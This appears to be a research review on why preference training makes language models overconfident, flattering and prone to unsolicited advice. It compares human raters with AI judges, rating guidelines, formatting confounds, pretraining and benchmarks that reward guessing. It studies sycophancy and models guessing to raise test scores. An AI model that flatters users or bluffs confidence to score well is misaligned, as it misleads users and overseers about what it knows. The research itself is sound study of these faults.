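Developers often have a language model compare answers, as they did for UltraFeedback and for Tülu 3, the open model family in Lambert's example of what DPO does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that GPT-4o wrote some of the answers for Tülu 3's supervised training and rated the newly generated comparisons for its DPO stage. Human raters may therefore have had little to do with the change in that example from four paragraphs of prose to numbered points and lists.

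If AI judges are responsible, they should favour the habit more than people do when both compare the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports such a comparison. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Rewriting can change other things by accident, so they also rewrote each altered answer to remove the feature. They then compared the two rewritten versions, since both would carry these side effects.

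The test of agreement used 100 messages that expressed an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. People chose the flattering version about 50 per cent of the time, while three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 per cent.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming human raters, because people and AI judges saw the same pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair differed mainly in one feature. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge who picks the flattering answer 80 per cent of the time scores it about 1.4 points higher than the other. If a model starts out flattering users half the time, training on that difference with b at 5 would raise the rate to 99.9 per cent, while training on the human choices would leave it unchanged.

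However, the AI judges also went through preference training. If human raters slightly preferred agreement, that training could have strengthened the preference in the models now used as judges. The experiment also measured flattery, which is different from decisiveness.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* is more relevant to decisiveness. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of answers to messages with no single correct answer. People had already compared the same pairs. The researchers used a small neural network to find recurring differences between the answers and a language model to describe them. They then estimated how much each difference affected an answer's chance of being preferred.

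Researchers found that AI judges lean towards concreteness and people towards flexibility or uncertainty. A model trained on AI judgements could therefore learn to express less doubt than human raters would like.

Other results from the same study make AI judges a poor explanation for unsolicited advice. The judges favoured answers about emotions and empathy more than people did, and answers about personal growth and challenge less. On questions from a legal advice forum, GPT-5.1 preferred answers that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures over answers that suggested steps such as a lawsuit or surveillance equipment. This preference was about 16 percentage points stronger than that of the forum's users. The legal comparison needs caution, because GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes on the specialist forums only about 30 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

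The two studies' findings are also hard to reconcile. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that AI judges favoured vague answers much more than people did, which seems inconsistent with a general preference for concreteness. The paper tested vagueness mostly on scientific questions, where a vague answer made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. An AI judge might favour such an answer because it seems to cover everything.

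AI judges can also influence a model without labelling any of its training data. Wang and colleagues assessed the models they trained with HelpSteer3 partly on MT Bench, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo scores the answers. Their best model's score rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model selects for the AI judge's preferences, even if people made every comparison used in training.

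### What developers ask for

Raters may reward decisive answers because developers instruct them to. If so, their choices should change when the instructions change, whereas raters who prefer decisive answers themselves should keep choosing them.

Bai and colleagues gave their crowd workers few rules for judging responses, but for the helpfulness data they told workers to ask the model for help or advice, or to have it accomplish a task. Workers could discuss any topic, but the data probably contained many more people who wanted something done than people who wanted to be heard. Even if raters chose sensibly between responses to those messages, a model could learn from their choices that every message calls for a solution. If so, adding conversations in which people only want to talk would weaken the habit of offering solutions, even with the same raters.

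Some of what the model learned may also reflect how a few people understood "helpful". When Anthropic's researchers vetted their workforce, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. Workers and researchers agreed on the better reply only about 63 per cent of the time.

Later guidelines were more detailed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told raters to consider first whether a reply followed instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were also told to prefer replies that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer, to prefer replies that challenged a false premise, and to penalise irrelevant extra information. Raters who followed these rules would discourage overconfidence and some unrequested additions.

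The same guidelines could still count against clarifying questions. In one example, a user requests a five-day itinerary in Portugal with a focus on surfing, and raters should check that the answer contains an itinerary, covers five days in Portugal and includes plenty of surfing. A reply that only asked whether the user had ever surfed would contain no itinerary, so it would do badly on the most important criterion. The guidelines also favour complete answers, as HelpSteer3's do.

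Unclear requests also caused problems in this team's earlier dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that during data collection the researchers clarified how raters should judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Before that, raters presumably had to decide for themselves whether making a good guess was more helpful than asking a clarifying question.

Developers also publish norms for the models themselves. In the first version of its Model Spec (2024), OpenAI said a model in a live conversation should ask a clarifying question instead of guessing when a request is noticeably unclear. In its constitution for Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks them to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to share relevant information by default. Both documents are more explicit about questions and assumptions than the brief instructions Bai and colleagues describe.

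Anthropic's norm on sharing information could lead models to give some unrequested advice. Someone who asks how to word a resignation letter might want to know that resigning will cost them a bonus, and a model that mentions it is doing what its developer intended. But neither Anthropic's norm nor OpenAI's recommends giving a five-step plan to someone who is grieving. Models that guess at unclear requests also fall short of OpenAI's norm, so the published norms can't explain that behaviour. The instructions given to commercial raters might explain it, but companies rarely release them.

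### Length, lists and weaker answers

Decisive answers often differ from tentative ones in other ways that raters like. If those differences explain the raters' choices, the preference for decisiveness should disappear when researchers compare answers that differ only in decisiveness.

Formatting is a serious confound for advice. Besides its rewriting experiment, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train its reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose the answer with the list 65.5 per cent of the time. In the rewriting experiment, reward models chose the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

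Recommendations are easier to format as a list than listening responses are, so a rater who prefers five numbered steps to "That sounds frightening. When is the presentation?" may be responding to the layout. Under the *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines, raters should prefer the better-formatted answer when the user hasn't asked for a particular format. To measure a preference for advice, a researcher would have to write the steps as prose about as long as the listening response.

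Researchers can also correct for length afterwards. The study of AI judges' preferences used this formula for each feature:

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βD + γL)))

D is 1 if answer 1 shows more of the feature and 0 if answer 2 does. L is the standardised difference in word count between the answers. The γ term accounts for the effect of length, so β estimates the effect of the feature between answers of similar length. This doesn't correct for formatting or accuracy, which would need their own terms.

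Accuracy is harder to correct for because someone has to check the answers. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong more often than confident ones.

Reward models can turn such a confound into a preference that people don't have. In the training data, raters chose the answer with more jargon only 54.4 per cent of the time. Yet in the rewriting experiment, where jargon was the main difference between the answers, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Across all five features, the correlation between an answer having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

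A reward model may learn to treat jargon as a sign of expertise and then reward it where it adds nothing. The same could happen with confident wording, which would help to explain why Fein and colleagues found such large penalties for hedging. In that case, raters would have chosen good answers for good reasons, but the reward model would have learned to reward the confident wording that often came with them. Researchers could test this by having people and reward models judge the same hedged and plain answers.

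### Pretraining and model size

A model might also learn to be decisive from the text it trains on before anyone rates its answers. On an advice forum, the replies to a complaint mostly contain advice, and people who don't know the answer to a question rarely post to say so. A model that predicts such text well would pick up both patterns. If this explanation is right, the habits should appear before preference training and grow stronger as models get better at predicting text.

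In an early study of sycophancy, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views. Among the models with RLHF, more training did not consistently increase sycophancy, which seemed to fall in one size of model. Some critics conclude that the models had simply learned that text with a particular slant tends to continue with the same slant, and the results seem to support this explanation.

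Preference training may still contribute to sycophancy despite this result, because at the largest size, the model without RLHF was less sycophantic than the models with it. Later work by Sharma and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues also found that some forms of sycophancy grow or first appear after pretraining.

Pretraining is also a poor explanation for confident wording, because the GPT-3 models that Zhou and colleagues compared produced more certainty markers than hedges only after RLHF. It does not explain why Mistral became worse during DPO at choosing when to ask questions, either.

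Pretraining remains a plausible source of unsolicited advice. Chiu and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show when the habit began. A pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose could help. It would give 200 messages, including 100 about distress or loneliness, to three versions of Tülu 3: one with supervised training only, one after DPO, and one after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. For each reply, they would calculate

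ratio = (validation moves + 1) / (redirection moves + 1)

A validation move is a sentence that affirms the user's feelings, and a redirection move is one that turns to coping strategies, resources or solutions. If the ratio of validation to redirection moves fell sharply after DPO, preference training would be the more likely cause of the advice. If the ratio was already low after supervised training, the cause would be earlier, perhaps in the example answers that GPT-4o wrote. Neither result would be evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o rated the new DPO comparisons.

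### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame overconfidence partly on how developers score models. Most widely used tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on a quarter of the rest. It scores 60 with no false claims if it admits what it doesn't know, and 70 with 30 false claims if it guesses. A developer who chooses between these two versions by score will choose the one that guesses.

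Taking away k points for each wrong answer changes the incentive. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth more than "I don't know" only if

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

If a test deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If the test deducts 3 points, the threshold is 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold in the test's instructions to indicate how cautious the model should be.

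This explanation does not depend on human raters. It predicts that models will guess most readily on the kinds of question that tests contain, and that they will stop guessing when wrong answers lose points, even if developers keep the same raters. The small open models that lost points for misplaced confidence were usually well calibrated, which fits the second prediction.

Tests that give a point for each correct answer reward answering, regardless of how sure the answer sounds. "I'm not certain, but probably Nouakchott" earns the same point as "Nouakchott". Such tests can explain why models seldom decline to answer, but not why they drop their hedges or advise someone who hasn't asked a question. Automatic rewards for completing a task create a similar pressure on agents, but those rewards come from training on tasks, not from tests of knowledge.

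### Ratings without a settled preference

All the explanations so far assume that a rating reflects a stable opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged nearly the same thing twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were, although the prompts in each pair were less alike.

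In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the message, the reply and the model were identical. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases (57 per cent) to be "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentage doesn't show that most ratings are meaningless.

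Purely random ratings can't explain why models lean towards decisive answers, because random choices favour neither side. They can hide a real preference. Suppose 40 per cent of votes are coin tosses and the other voters choose the more confident answer 70 per cent of the time. The overall figure is then

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62

This matches the 62 per cent that Findeis and colleagues' data imply for Chatbot Arena. The share of random votes is unknown, but if it is large, people who read both answers carefully could have a strong preference even though the average is modest.

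Inconsistent raters can also err in the same direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test decisiveness, but careless raters could plausibly favour an answer that looks finished at a glance. If so, raters who give the same verdict when they see a pair again would show a weaker preference for decisive answers.

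Repeating a question won't reveal whether a rater understands it as the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean actionable will choose a plan over a listening response every time, even if the developer meant something else. The same rater might choose differently if asked, "Which reply would this person rather receive?"

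Raters' judgements could also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may start to prefer different answers. If 20 per cent of ratings came from people in that state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that kind would rise by 3 points (20 per cent of 15), for example from 50 per cent to 53 per cent. That shift is about as large as the tilt against hedges in the datasets Zhou and colleagues examined, and training could enlarge it in the same way.

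They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data from people who rate training comparisons. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive posts. Even if they are right, distressed raters would favour immediate acknowledgement and strong validation, with any move towards solutions coming later, which is nearly the opposite of unsolicited advice. Their proposed audit would therefore be more useful for explaining emotional sycophancy than why a grieving user gets a list of steps.

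### Perhaps decisive answers are better

The simplest alternative is that raters choose decisive answers because those answers are more useful. Most people who ask a question want an answer, and a reply that covers everything saves them from asking again. On this view, training has taught models something true about what users want, and the complaints come from a minority of conversations where the usual approach fails.

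Some evidence supports this view. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved their larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so training on raters' choices did not simply make the models more willing to assert falsehoods. In Findeis and colleagues' data, answers that were more correct also tended to be more confident. Wu and colleagues found that needless questions annoyed users.

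The argument that raters prefer decisive answers because they are more useful is least convincing where researchers have measured quality separately. Hosking and colleagues' raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers, and many of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave correct answers lower scores when they were hedged. Usefulness alone would not explain either result. But both results concern factual claims. Raters may still be right to prefer decisive advice, which can't be checked against an agreed correct answer.

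Advice can also be useful on average but harmful in particular cases. For example, most people who send a certain kind of complaint may want a plan, while some want to talk. The developer then needs a model that can tell these people apart, because discouraging advice in general would make the majority worse off.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate many of these causes by having people judge the same answers twice, once on reading them and again after using them. They would start with ordinary questions and personal messages, and produce versions of each answer that differed only in decisiveness, with the same length, formatting and facts. The double rewriting from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* would help with this, but people would have to check that the facts matched.

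The three parts of decisiveness need separate tests. Researchers can change how confident an answer sounds without changing its content, but adding a recommendation or answering more of the question at once changes the content. To test those two, researchers would aim to compare replies of similar length and care, such as one that makes a single suggestion and one that asks a single good question.

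Outside raters, AI judges and the people who wrote the messages would all compare the versions immediately. Some raters would receive explicit instructions to value questions and appropriate doubt, while others would be asked only to choose the more helpful answer. Every rater would see a few pairs twice.

The people who wrote the messages would then act on an answer. Someone who had asked a factual question would find out whether the reply was right, and a nervous speaker would give the presentation. Nobody can give the same presentation for the first time twice, so researchers would randomly assign each person one version of the answer and compare the groups' later ratings and results. People who received a clarifying question would need to be able to answer it and get a full reply, or the experiment would repeat the fault of single-turn comparisons.

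| Explanation | Result it predicts |
|---|---|
| Raters overvalue decisiveness | Raters prefer the decisive version at first, but people who use it do no better and rate it no higher |
| Decisive answers are better | The advantage remains after use |
| AI judges are responsible | AI judges prefer the decisive version much more than people do |
| Instructions are responsible | The preference changes with the guidelines |
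| Length or formatting is responsible | The preference disappears when these match |
| Ratings are unstable | Raters often reverse their choice when they see a pair again |

If neither people nor AI judges preferred decisive answers, pretraining and tests that reward guessing would become more likely causes. Even if they clearly did prefer decisive answers, that wouldn't prove the preference had shaped a model. To show that, researchers would have to train copies of the same starting model on the different sets of judgements and count how often each copy hedged, asked questions and gave advice. If the copy trained on people's immediate choices gave much more unwanted advice than the copy trained on ratings people gave after using the answers, the timing of the judgement would be a large part of the problem.

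The experiment would need many raters from different places. Detecting a 55 per cent preference with 80 per cent reliability takes about 800 independent judgements, and raters who share an employer and working conditions may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.
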